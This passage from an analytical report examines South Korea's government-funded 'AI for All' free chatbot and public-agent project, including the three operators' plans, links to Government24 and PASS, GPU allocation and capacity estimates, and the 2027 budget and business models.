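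The developer of a check-up agent would start on PlayMCP. They could test, for example, whether the model calls the agent at the right moment, passes on the correct date, and gives a sensible answer when the clinic is full. Kakao would check the agent for risks to users and their personal data before listing it. Users could find it in the marketplace, or the service could recommend it when someone asked about a check-up.

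Being recommended by the AI may matter more than being listed. An app store usually displays several competing apps, but an AI may suggest only one during a conversation, so a small developer could pass every test and still get almost no users. Kakao will also have to decide how to treat outside companies that compete with its partners, such as a bank that wants to offer the same service as Shinhan.

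Kakao was still planning the marketplace in late November, 최 and 윤 reported. NIPA also intends to open AI for All to outside agent companies. From 2027 it will add agents for tasks such as booking tickets on KTX, the country's high-speed trains. Small developers would benefit if NIPA and all three operators accepted the same MCP tools. Otherwise a five-person company might have to adapt and test its agent three times to reach every operator's users.

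### Start-ups outside the consortium

Kim said the tender's terms made it hard for some start-ups that Kakao wanted to work with to become formal members, because they had impaired capital, meaning that losses had eaten into the money their shareholders had paid in. Kakao set up a separate alliance for them, which is also open to companies that arrived after the bid. The alliance had 19 companies by mid-October, according to *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'* (정, 2026).

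The restriction is understandable, because a partner's bankruptcy could disrupt a national service. But start-ups often lose money for years while they build a product, so the restriction can exclude some of the companies that the tender's points for supporting the Korean AI industry were meant to help.

The alliance is a reasonable way around this, though it gives start-ups a weaker position than membership would. They can help develop services, but their place in the project depends on their arrangement with Kakao. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the product at Kakao, said the company was drawing up standards for cooperation so that users could get each partner's work through one service. For a start-up short of money, it also matters whether those standards settle how and when it gets paid.

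### What Kakao showed in October

Kakao presented its service's screens and main functions at its annual developer conference in Yongin, south of Seoul, on 14 October. Kim said Kakao presented before the other operators because of the conference date. The project has 34 participants, and the session's title was a question about whether gathering good AIs together would make an AI for All.

Yoo said that the service would open with suggested questions on subjects such as welfare benefits and festivals. Users could ask which benefits suited them, add where they lived and their circumstances, and receive guidance based on both. They would not need to know which tool to use or to word their request perfectly. The suggestions should help people who have never used a chatbot, since an empty text box doesn't show them what the service can do.

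Kakao also wants to let users create agents by describing them, as part of improvements planned from 2027. In Yoo's example, a user asks for an agent that helps to book health check-ups. The user decides its role, the order of its tasks and when it must ask for confirmation. The confirmation points are a good feature because they would let people set limits before the agent acts. But designing an agent is likely to appeal to people already comfortable with AI, so it would do less for equal access than the suggested questions.

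The beta was to include only some functions, and Kakao wanted to learn whether people who tried it came back. It does not appear to have published any results yet. Return visits are a sensible measure for a chatbot but can be misleading for an agent. A person who successfully applies for a benefit may not need to return for months, while someone whose application fails may come back three times in a week. Kakao would also need to count completed tasks.

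Toktok Baksa will be one of several AI services in KakaoTalk. The app already offers ChatGPT and an assistant called Kanana in KakaoTalk, which follows the context of a conversation and offers help unprompted, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*. It also has AI 국민비서, an assistant for public services that Kakao developed with the interior ministry.

The day before the AI for All session, Kakao introduced another assistant, Kanana Space. The user swipes the screen with two fingers and speaks, and Kakao's character Ryan answers (정, 2026, *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영*). In one example, Ryan summarises the user's work messages and points out that one needs a reply by 11 o'clock. Kakao planned a closed beta for December, the same month as the launch of AI for All.

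A few people could therefore have five AI services in one messaging app by the end of the year. They may not know which one to ask, especially since Boksimi and Ryan are both characters that answer questions. Kakao also has a commercial interest in the other services. It plans to split off a company for KakaoTalk and AI, with a target of about 1 trillion won in AI revenue in 2030. The free government-backed service may then have to compete with Kakao's own products for the best place on the screen.

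## How the services connect to government systems

A chatbot can use public websites to explain how to apply for a housing benefit, but it needs access to a government system to submit the application. The science ministry doesn't own the most important of these systems. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety runs Government24, the state's online portal for certificates and applications. That ministry also has its own AI assistant, available through Naver and Kakao since March 2026, which can already do part of what the three operators are promising.

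### The four jobs of a public AI agent

A public AI agent should find a public service a user needs, tell them about it in advance, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. The government's English-language article, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, describes a more modest agent that assists with searches and applications. An agent that filled in a form and left the user to submit it would fit the English description but arguably not the Korean one.

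For example, a 25-year-old who has just rented a first flat could get help with the rent. The agent only needs a good list of schemes to find the right one, but to suggest it unprompted, the agent also needs information showing that the person has moved. Checking eligibility requires details such as the person's age, income and lease, some of which the person may get wrong. To apply, the agent needs a government system that will accept the application.

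The National Pension shows how answering a question differs from carrying out a transaction. A chatbot needs only the rules to explain who may join voluntarily, but to tell a user how many months they have paid in, it must verify their identity and access their private record. Enrolling the user commits them to paying contributions, so a mistaken enrolment could cost them money and take effort to undo, while a wrong explanation may only waste some time.

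People seem to want help with public services. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 that Financial News commissioned, 68.5% wanted to use AI for All for searches and questions, and 38.6% wanted guidance on government support and public services or help applying for them (이, 2026, *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야*). The survey combined guidance and applications in one answer option, so it doesn't show how many people want the AI to complete a transaction. Its age range also leaves out many of the older people the project is most intended to reach.

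The first version may do all four jobs for only a few services. At the July briefing, Lee Jong-geun of the science ministry described the work for 2026 as linking some public functions to a chatbot.

### Government24 and PASS

On Government24, a person normally looks for the document they need, proves who they are, chooses what the document should show and then prints it or receives it electronically. This works well for people who know the document's official name, but an AI could help those who only know that their bank wants a document showing their address.

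PASS is an identity app that SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus run together. To verify their identity on a website, users enter their name and phone number, then confirm the request in the app, usually with a PIN or fingerprint. The carrier can vouch for them because it checked their identity when they opened the phone line.

The app can also display a resident registration card or driving licence, but the interior ministry wants to end that function because of concerns about forgery. The three carriers jointly objected, arguing that the bigger problem was how people checked the cards (박, *PASS 신분증 폐지 기류에 통신 3사 반발…QR 검증 강화 제안*, 2026). At the end of August, they began a campaign encouraging people to verify the cards by scanning a QR code (이데일리, *신분증 위·변조 막는다…통신 3사, 'PASS QR' 검증 캠페인*, 2026).

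SK Telecom should still be able to use PASS to confirm a user's identity if the app loses the card display, because the two functions are separate. But the dispute is awkward because SK Telecom needs cooperation on its certificates from the same ministry that is trying to remove part of its identity app.

The state also issues its own mobile identity card, which has the same legal force as the plastic one. 김 (2026) reported in *세금으로 만든 모바일 신분증, 부처 칸막이에 막혀 '반쪽' 전락* that the card is much less useful online because one ministry handles identity cards and another handles online identity checks. A bill to amend the E-Government Act might fix this and give the operators an alternative to PASS, but on 17 November it was still before a parliamentary committee.

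### How a user would get a certificate

Suppose a bank asks someone for a copy of their resident registration, which lists a household's members and address. They ask SK Telecom's A.dot All to get one. SK Telecom plans to link its service to Government24 and PASS so that it can issue this document and others, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. It has also promised that users will give final approval before the AI acts. It does not appear to have published the full sequence of steps, so those marked "inferred" are based on how such services usually work.

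| Step | Basis | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the document, and the model recognises which one they mean | Inferred | The model chooses a similar document, such as the extract that covers only one person |
| 2. The service asks what the copy should show | Inferred | The user guesses, and the bank rejects the copy |
| 3. The user proves their identity through PASS | Link announced, details inferred | The user has no smartphone, or the phone contract is in a relative's name |
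| 4. The user approves the request | Final approval promised, details inferred | The user agrees without reading, or the approval covers more than this one document |
| 5. Government24 receives the request and issues the document | Link announced, method inferred | The portal is down, or it does not accept requests from this service |
| 6. The user receives the document and passes it to the bank | Inferred | The bank does not accept the format |

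The language model only needs to interpret the request and perhaps ask about the options. Ordinary software can handle the identity check, the approval and the request to Government24. The model shouldn't write any of the certificate, because it might change a digit when retyping an address. A file that comes straight from Government24 contains exactly what the state has on record.

A less obvious problem is that a lost connection can lead to duplicate requests. If Government24 issues the document but its reply never arrives, the service may treat the request as failed and send it again. An extra certificate does no harm, but a second benefit application could confuse the office that receives it. The usual solution is to give each request its own number so that the receiving system can ignore repeats.

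Step 2 may cause the most everyday trouble. A bank may want a copy showing how everyone in the household is related, while the user would rather not share more than necessary. An agent that just used the default settings would be little better than the portal. A good agent would ask who the document was for and suggest the right options, which could save the user a second trip to the bank.

### What the 83 certificates include

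SK Telecom says that its service will issue 83 kinds of certificate. 안 and 정 name only one, the copy of a resident registration, and there seems to be no public list of the other 82. How useful the function will be depends more on whether the 83 include the documents people need most often than on the total.

It is also uncertain when the certificates will be available. 서 (2026) reported in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산* that SK Telecom planned to release a chatbot first and then develop it into an agent that could apply for public services and issue certificates. In late November, 최 and 윤 still described the certificates as a function SK Telecom would develop.

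The interior ministry's assistant already issues about 100 kinds of electronic certificate and can submit them to the office or company that needs them, so the 83 certificates alone are unlikely to attract people who already use the assistant.

### The interior ministry's own AI assistants

The existing assistant is called AI 국민비서, roughly "AI secretary for the people". The ministry began a trial of it with Naver and Kakao in March. Besides issuing certificates, it can look up and book about 1,200 public facilities that would otherwise stand empty. The Kakao version has accepted spoken requests since May. Users of the Naver version said it made it easier to get the documents for a *jeonse* loan, according to 서울신문's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). (In a *jeonse* lease, the tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent and often borrows the money.)

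On 17 September, the ministry added the National Pension to the Kakao version (한, 2026, *국민연금도 카톡으로 묻고 신청한다…'AI 국민비서' 서비스 확대*). After proving their identity, users can see how much they have paid in and for how many months. Voluntary enrolment was due to be added at the end of September. The assistant would check whether a user could join, show the expected contribution and send the application.

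The pension function checks eligibility and applies for the user, which is very close to what the tender asks of a public AI agent. The user still has to know that voluntary enrolment exists. The function suggests that the main obstacle is getting each service to open its system, as the pension service did, rather than the technology.

Another ministry service, the older 국민비서 (without "AI" in its name), could supply the missing notice. It sends official reminders and notices to people's phones. It has 19 million users, and the ministry added 19 kinds of notice this year, for a total of 130, according to *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대* (한, 2026). The new ones include decisions on workplace injury claims and reminders to renew the personal customs code that people need to shop from abroad.

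The ministry has also tested AI on Government24 itself. The trial, AI Government24, began on 9 March and had 28.48 million cumulative users in about three months, according to *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입* (최, 2026). That is more than half the population, so the figure probably counts many people more than once. The ministry plans to let users get documents through conversation alone, introducing the function in stages from the end of 2026, according to *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화* (한, 2026).

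| Service | Who provides it | What it does | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 국민비서 | Interior ministry | Sends 130 kinds of official notice | Running |
| AI 국민비서 | Interior ministry, with Naver and Kakao | Issues certificates, books public facilities and, on Kakao, handles some pension services | Trial since March |
| AI Government24 | Interior ministry | Answers questions about public services | Trial since March; documents planned in stages from the end of 2026 |
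| Public AI agent in AI for All | The three operators, for the science ministry | Should find services, give notice, check eligibility and apply | Due on 15 December |

At the turn of the year, three AI services could therefore offer someone the same certificate. This duplication may not last, because the interior ministry told the cabinet in August that it would connect Government24, 국민비서 and 혜택알리미, which alerts people to benefits, and offer them from 2027 as a single service, also called AI 국민비서 (박, 2026, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*).

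Kim Hyung-chul, who heads the National Information Society Agency, wants to connect the government's systems so that people can use one AI instead of searching through separate portals, according to 장 (2026) in *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것*.

The government does not seem to have explained how a single assistant from the interior ministry fits with three from the science ministry. The most sensible arrangement would be for the interior ministry to run the connections and for AI for All to use them, which would spare each operator from building its own link to every office. There are signs that the government is moving this way. Minister Bae told the cabinet that the government's own AI services would gradually join AI for All, and the science ministry discussed links with public AI agents when it met the operators, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI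 for Everyone' services*. It would be worse if the two ministries competed for the same users and each kept its best connections for its own assistants.

### How the three operators' plans differ

SK Telecom's plans for public services concentrate on documents and records. These include the certificates and the check-up, treatment and prescription records that its planned health functions depend on. The Government24 link probably won't be enough for the health functions. Health records come mainly from the National Health Insurance Service and hospitals, so SK Telecom will need their agreement and separate consent from the user.

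KT wants to tell people about public benefits before they ask. This is the most ambitious of the plans in one respect, because the AI has to assess everyone it might notify, and most people don't qualify for most benefits. If 500 of 10,000 users qualify for a grant, and the AI is right about 95% of those who qualify and 95% of those who don't, it will notify 475 people who qualify and 475 who don't.

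| Users | Number | Receive a notice | Receive no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Do not qualify | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |

Half of the notices would go to people who can't get the grant, even though the AI is right 95% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general and gets worse for rarer benefits. KT could word its notices carefully ("you may qualify") and ask a question or two before mentioning a form. Official data on age, household and income would help more, if the ministries agreed to share it and the user consented. The 25 people who get no notice are harder to help, because they won't know the AI has missed them.

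Kakao wants users to be able to apply for public services in the same chat where they will shop, book and pay. It probably has a head start, since KakaoTalk already carries the interior ministry's assistant, AI 국민비서, and lets users look up their pension records. But Kakao may need new permission before Toktok Baksa can use a connection that the ministry opened for AI 국민비서.

| Operator | Main public function | Access it needs | What users would notice first if it failed |
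|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Certificates and health records | Government24, PASS and the holders of health records | A missing or unsuitable document |
| KT | Advance notice of benefits | Rules for each benefit and facts about the user | Notices for benefits they can't get |
| Kakao | Applications within a chat | A system at each office that accepts applications | A form that they have to finish elsewhere |

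These are differences of emphasis, because the tender requires all three operators to provide a public AI agent. SK Telecom's agent will also need to find benefits, and KT's will also need a way to apply for them.

### What Bae promised for December

AsiaOne reports that Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the service would include a chatbot to help with government services, including taxes and issuing certificates. It would also detect users' locations and suggest relevant services. The Korea Herald adds that Bae promised agent functions that connect with government systems.

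"Help" with taxes could range from giving advice to filing a return. The interior ministry's August plan includes round-the-clock AI tax advice on deductions, filing deadlines and relief. An operator could offer this in December without access to anyone's tax records. To file a return, the AI would need the user's income data and a connection to the National Tax Service. Kakao plans a specialised tax agent, 박 reported in August, but that could also start with advice.

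A user's current location would be useful for finding the nearest public office or an event, but it is a poor guide to benefits, which often depend on the person's registered address. Someone who lives in Incheon and works in Seoul could be shown Seoul grants that they can't get. For benefits, the AI should ask for the registered address or, with permission, get it from Government24.

Bae also told the cabinet that development would proceed in stages and might not finish until the end of 2027, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. At the time, the operators were testing the services with people involved in the project, so few outsiders, if any, had tried to get a certificate or apply for a benefit through them. The December launch could technically satisfy the tender with one or two working transactions and a chatbot that explains how to do the others.

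### The agents planned for 2027

NIPA plans to add agents for KTX train tickets and guidance on public benefits in 2027, and to bring in the results of the government's existing AI projects for everyday life. Those projects are part of a government programme called AX, short for AI transformation.

Booking a train is in some ways harder than issuing a certificate, because the last seat on a holiday train may be gone within minutes. The agent has to check the seats, get the user's approval and pay before somebody else buys the ticket. Paying without asking would be faster, but the agent might book the wrong train. As with a restaurant booking, the user could set limits in advance.

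Fairness is also an issue when seats are scarce, because an agent that checks for cancellations every few seconds would get a seat before someone refreshing the page by hand. Korail, the state company that runs KTX, would have to decide how often the operators' agents could check and whether to reserve some seats for people who book without AI.

The benefit agent could overlap with KT's advance notices and with the benefit alerts in the interior ministry's planned assistant. If NIPA builds one agent that all three operators can use, it could apply the same eligibility rules everywhere. Otherwise, KT and Kakao might give a family conflicting answers about whether it qualifies for a benefit.

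### Permission to use public systems

The science ministry said on 28 August that it would immediately set up a working group with the operators and hold talks with other ministries about linking public data, 안 reported. On 26 November, 최 and 윤 reported that the ministry was still pursuing those talks. The reports of the December announcements mention no agreement. Individual offices may have given permission without announcing it, but less than three weeks before the launch there was no public list of the systems the operators could use.

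The government planned to settle data access and the expansion of the service before the launch, after considering the beta results. Waiting for the beta makes some sense because a trial shows which data the agents need, but it leaves operators little time to build what the decisions allow. An operator that learns in December that it may use a benefits system will probably not have a reliable connection to it by the 15th.

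An AI industry source told 이 in November that the government had no common standard for how much access these privately built services should have to public data and administrative systems, and expected this to make development difficult. Public institutions say they can't give private AI companies general access to administrative or personal information. Each use has to meet the legal conditions for that type of data and that purpose.

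The institutions have reasonable grounds for keeping permissions narrow. An operator that wants to issue resident registrations doesn't need everyone's welfare records, and a narrow permission limits the damage if something goes wrong. But narrow permissions take time to arrange. An operator that wants 40 services from 20 institutions may need 20 separate agreements, and the slowest will often be for the services that people find hardest to use. A common standard could help by setting the same security conditions for every agreement while letting each institution decide what to share.

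Besides permission, the connection requires an official API from the institution. Without one, an AI agent could try to use the website as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking buttons. This tends to fail when the office redesigns a page, and it may require the user to hand over a login that gives access to far more than the task requires. With an official API, the institution can allow a single action, such as issuing a certificate. It can also record each request and block any service that misuses the API.

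The interior ministry has already built some of what the operators need. It opened the pension service functions to private websites and apps, not only to Kakao. From December, Woori Bank's app and others were due to offer two of these functions, which let people report that they have resumed contributions and apply for help with contributions on a low income. If the operators of AI for All can use the same route, they may be able to add pension services quickly. In September, Hwang Kyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, also described plans to rebuild the state's public data, laws and information systems around AI, according to *“행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도* (강, 2026).

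Experts also want the government to decide when an institution should accept an AI as acting for a user. This is easiest to decide when the AI prepares a form and the user reads and submits it, because the user is clearly the one applying. It is harder when the user has told the AI to "apply for anything I qualify for" and the AI submits a form three months later. The user may have changed jobs or moved in with a partner by then, so the form could contain a false statement without the user knowing.

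Until there are clear rules, the operators should ask users to approve each application. This would make the agent slower, but most people apply for benefits only a few times a year and can spare a minute to check a form. The AI would still save them much of the work by finding the benefit and filling in most of the answers.

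## Computing power, funding and user targets

In 2026, the government is supporting the three operators with processors. From 2027, it also plans to pay part of their running costs, and the services with the most users will get the most computing power. The operators have set high user targets, and whether they have enough GPUs to meet them depends mostly on how often people return to the services.

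### The 512 GPUs for 2026

The three consortia share 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Nam gives this as the combined figure, as did the ministry in July. 박 wrote at the end of August that the ministry would give the consortia 512 "each", in differing amounts. That can't be right, since the amounts wouldn't differ if each consortium received 512.

In July, the ministry proposed that if it chose three operators, the top-scoring one would get 256 GPUs and the others 128 each. It could still adjust the numbers based on the companies' requests and scores, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*. Neither the ministry nor the operators appear to have published the final split. If SK Telecom came first, as Kim reports, and the ministry kept to its proposal, the company would get 256.

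*흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다* (이, 2026) reported that the ministry values one B200 GPU at 6.6 million won a month and counts four months of support, from September to December. At that rate, the whole award is worth about 13.5 billion won and 128 GPUs are worth about 3.4 billion, a small sum for companies as large as KT or Kakao. The price looks realistic, since the official estimate for each team's GPUs in the sovereign foundation model project works out to 6.7 million won per GPU a month.

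Most of those four months will go to building and testing, and the public will use the services for only the last 17 days of the year. Lee Myeon-seong of NIPA said in July that the operators could also use the GPUs to develop and improve their services whenever the chips would otherwise be idle. This makes sense for a chatbot, because few people use one overnight.

### What the operators are aiming for

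The operators announced their targets at the September briefing, according to 김. The targets are for monthly active users, meaning people who use a service at least once in a given month.

| Operator | End of 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 5 million | 10 million | None announced |
| Kakao | 5 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| KT | Up to 5 million, still under review | Capacity for up to 20 million | None announced |

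KT's 20 million is the number of people its system should be able to handle, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures for 2027.

With the launch on 15 December, the first targets look very ambitious. To reach 5 million users by 31 December, a service starting from zero would need about 294,000 new users every day. Kakao could get there if one in ten KakaoTalk users opened the service once, and SK Telecom could if half of A.dot's users tried A.dot All. Both are possible with enough notifications, but most of those users would just be trying the service out.

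According to 박, the project aims for at least 10 million monthly users. The three targets for the end of 2026 add up to as many as 15 million, but that total counts a person three times if they try all three services, which people comparing them in launch week are quite likely to do.

### Whether 128 GPUs are enough

A rough calculation for an operator with 128 GPUs and 5 million monthly users goes like this:

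1. Each GPU has to serve about 39,000 monthly users.
2. If a tenth of them use the service on a given day, that is about 3,900 people.
3. If each of them gets ten answers of 500 tokens, the GPU has to produce about 19.5 million tokens a day.
4. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 226 tokens a second.

The 5 million is a target, the 128 comes from the July proposal, and the daily share, the number of answers and their length are assumptions. Demand also varies during the day. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) assumes that peak demand is six times the daily average, which would raise the figure to about 1,360 tokens a second.

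Nam also cites an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second running Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an operator with 128 GPUs would use only 14% of its capacity at the busiest time. By Nam's own calculation, 256 GPUs could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each asked four questions.

But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. For example, written-out reasoning can multiply the number of tokens. The next table uses the same 5 million users, 128 GPUs and ten answers a day.

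| Share of monthly users active each day | Tokens per answer, including any reasoning | Average tokens per second per GPU | At six times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 226 | 1,360 |
| 20% | 500 | 452 | 2,710 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 1,130 | 6,780 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 2,260 | 13,560 |

Only the last case exceeds Nvidia's figure, but the operators may not get near 10,000 tokens a second. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3. If its speed fell in proportion, one GPU would produce about 1,020 tokens a second, too few even for the busiest time in the first case. This estimate is probably too low, since many models of that size use only some of their parameters for each token. SK Telecom can also send easy questions to a smaller model. It does not appear to have published a speed for A.X K2 on the B200.

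Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, said that about 2,000 B200s could serve around 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. At that ratio of about 5,000 daily users per GPU, 128 GPUs could serve about 640,000 people a day. An operator with 5 million monthly users would stay within that limit only if fewer than 13% of them used the service on any given day.

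With ten answers of 500 tokens and the same peak, Gong's ratio implies about 1,740 tokens a second from each GPU, roughly a sixth of Nvidia's benchmark figure. Gong's ratio is probably the better guide, because benchmarks tend to keep a chip evenly loaded, while a real service handles long conversations, uneven traffic and several models at once.

So 128 GPUs should be just about enough if people use the service occasionally, but too few if a quarter of them open it every day. An operator that ran short could make people wait or send more of their questions to a small model. Users would notice, but the service would still be free and technically keep its promise of unlimited use.

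In July, Lee Dong-soo, who runs the AI company 에이투시스, doubted that 512 GPUs would be enough if everyone came on the first day. A bigger model reduces the traffic an operator can handle, while a smaller one may give worse answers. Lee Myeon-seong replied that the number was sufficient because the 2026 project was for developing and launching services. That answer is reasonable for September to November but gives little indication of whether 512 GPUs will be enough on 15 December. 에이투시스 has since joined SK Telecom's consortium, so it now has to help solve this problem.

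The operators can add their own GPUs. Nam reported in July that they would have to estimate their traffic and invest accordingly, and 박 wrote that some consortia had decided to use GPUs they already owned. Neither reported how many GPUs this would add. Another 128 GPUs would halve every figure in the table, so these private GPUs could matter as much as the government's award.

### The budget for 2027

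On 1 September, the cabinet approved a budget proposal that included 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027. Three days later, the ministry explained how it would divide the money, according to *정부, 이용자 많은 '모두의 AI'에 GPU 더 준다* (김, 2026).

| Purpose | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 170 billion won | Rent for about 2,000 B200s |
| Running the services | 30 billion won | 10 billion for each consortium, for operations, stability and work with partners |
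| More agents | 50 billion won | Public agents, personalised search, and help for outside companies to offer agents on the three platforms |

The 170 billion won comes to about 7.1 million won per GPU per month over a full year, slightly more than the 2026 price. The operators would have nearly four times as many government GPUs as they have now.

The 250 billion won comes from the 2027 citizen-participation budget, which is meant for projects that the public proposes or helps to choose, although AI for All began as a presidential election pledge. It makes up more than 80% of that budget. 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*, reported that the budget had grown to 301 billion won, 22 times the 2026 amount. AI for All accounts for nearly all of the increase.

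The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, lists AI for All among the science ministry's priorities but gives no separate amount for it. The Assembly raised the ministry's total by 81.5 billion won and kept its AI spending at the proposed 9.4 trillion won. A deep cut to AI for All therefore seems unlikely, but the 250 billion won is still only a proposed figure.

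Support after 2027 is less certain. The ministry told bidders in July that it would settle the method and amount of support for 2027 to 2030 with other ministries and the Assembly. Kakao aims to reach 30 million users in 2030, so most of that growth would have to happen under budgets that nobody has approved yet.

### More GPUs for busier services

The government plans to check around March how many users each consortium has and how active they are. It will then divide the 2027 GPU money unequally, taking GPU use into account. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, expected operators with many active users to receive more. Kim wanted the operators to compete for users and on quality while working together on agents.

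There is a good case for this, because GPUs are expensive and an equal split could leave one service slow at busy times while another had idle chips. March is also a sensible time to check, because most people who were only curious in December will have stopped using the services by then.

But the rule could make an early lead permanent. A service with more GPUs can answer faster and use larger models, which attracts more users and earns it more GPUs at the next check. If Kakao does well at first because people see its service in KakaoTalk, SK Telecom may struggle to catch up even with a better service. The government could limit this by guaranteeing each operator a minimum number of GPUs and allocating only the rest by use.

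GPU use is also an awkward measure because wasteful services use more computing. If two operators each answer a million questions, but one uses half as much computing by sending easy questions to small models, a formula based on GPU use would give the efficient operator less money. Counting answers or active users would avoid that.

NIPA has a different rule for another pool of 16,832 government GPUs, which it will share among model developers, national projects and researchers in 2027. 최 (2026) reported in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* that a recipient which uses 20% or less of its capacity for the first two months must submit a plan for using more, and may eventually lose the GPUs. This rule suits companies training models, which can keep GPUs busy around the clock, but it would penalize a chatbot service for keeping the spare capacity it needs for the evening rush.

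It is unclear what happens between January and March 2027. The 2026 award covers the months up to December, and the government will divide the 2027 money only after checking the user numbers. Keeping the 2026 split until then would be simplest, but an operator with 128 GPUs and a popular service would have to rely on its own hardware for its first three months.

### What the operators may charge for

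The operators will have to raise the rest of the money themselves. Outside the essential functions, which must stay free, they can carry advertising or charge for advanced functions and specialised agents. 김 reported in August that the ministry allowed this because more capable agents use more tokens, provided the business model did not harm the service's public purpose.

The boundary between essential and advanced functions could cause arguments. Answering a question is clearly essential and managing investments clearly isn't, but analysing a long document or remembering a user's circumstances falls somewhere in between. An operator short of money would have a reason to improve the paid functions and leave the free ones as they were. A published list of free functions, reviewed every year, would make this easier to notice.

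The GPU cost per person is fairly small. If GPUs costing 170 billion won a year served 10 million people a day, they would cost about 47 won per person per day, or less than 5 won per answer if each person received ten answers a day. Advertising might cover that, but the operators also have to pay for staff, models and customer support.

Covering the same GPU bill with subscriptions looks harder. At a hypothetical price of 5,000 won a month, the operators would need about 2.8 million subscribers while also offering an unlimited free version. Only about 2 million people in South Korea pay for any generative AI.

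Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru said that the first stage had to be free and that each operator would have to work out its business model afterwards. Kim compared the service to the early internet, which had no good source of income until search advertising appeared. This comparison is optimistic because search engines could show advertisements beside a list of links, while a chatbot that gives a single recommendation has much less room for advertising before users stop trusting it.

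At the end of November, 최 and 윤 wrote that the project's unsolved problems still included finding a business model that could keep the service free after state support ends.

### Competing with free foreign chatbots

The operators also have to persuade people to use another chatbot. According to 김, the ministry says that 21 million of the country's roughly 23 million generative AI users are on free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. SK Telecom and Kakao aim to have a combined 20 million monthly users in 2027. To reach that target, they would have to win over nearly all of those free users or attract many of the roughly 28 million people who don't use generative AI.

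People can use more than one chatbot, so the operators don't need anyone to give up ChatGPT. Someone might ask ChatGPT to improve an essay and Toktok Baksa to find a housing benefit. Nam thought the government's 512 GPUs could be enough if AI for All played this supporting role. That would be a respectable result, though the services would do less to reduce dependence on foreign companies.

The promise of unlimited use may also attract the users who are most expensive to serve. Only heavy users reach the limits on free foreign chatbots, and Nam warned that paying customers of other services could bring their large workloads to a free one. Suppose a service has 500,000 daily users who each need 5,000 tokens. If just 1% of them used 500,000 tokens a day, which a software-writing agent could easily do, total demand would nearly double.

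New users can also be expensive to serve. Nam pointed out that the service is mainly for people unfamiliar with AI, and that costs rise as conversations get longer. Someone unsure how to phrase a question may need eight attempts where an experienced user needs two. An official at an AI company told Nam that the launch schedule looked feasible, but that it was unclear how the operators would pay for tokens.

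Gong replied for the government that the 250 billion won is enough. It may well be enough for a chatbot with 10 million daily users, since the ministry's estimate is cautious. Agents are harder to budget for, because one task can take many steps and the ministry wants to expand them in the same year.

The government also argues that the service is worth funding. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy adviser, wrote in July that access to AI should now count as a basic right. Kim argued that free AI would make the technology part of everyday life and that public agents would then create a market built on it. SK Telecom's chief executive said in September that Korean AI had become good enough to use without inconvenience and had the advantage of understanding Korean life and institutions. The executive also warned that daily life could come to a halt if people relied on a foreign service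 and lost access to it.

The argument about losing access justifies having a Korean service available, but it gives people little reason to use one today. A backup that few people use still has some value, but it wouldn't meet the operators' user targets.

Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, worries that the government could take business from private companies if it developed its own chatbots for the public (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Ko would prefer public institutions to buy Korean companies' existing AI services, which would give startups a record of sales to show other customers.

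AI for All partly answers this objection, because private companies build and run the services. But a Korean startup outside the three consortia still has to compete with a free product backed by government GPUs. ChatGPT can survive that competition more easily than a small company that sells a Korean writing assistant. The 50 billion won for agents should help some of these companies if they are willing to offer their products through SK Telecom, KT or Kakao.

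### Why the ministry counts users

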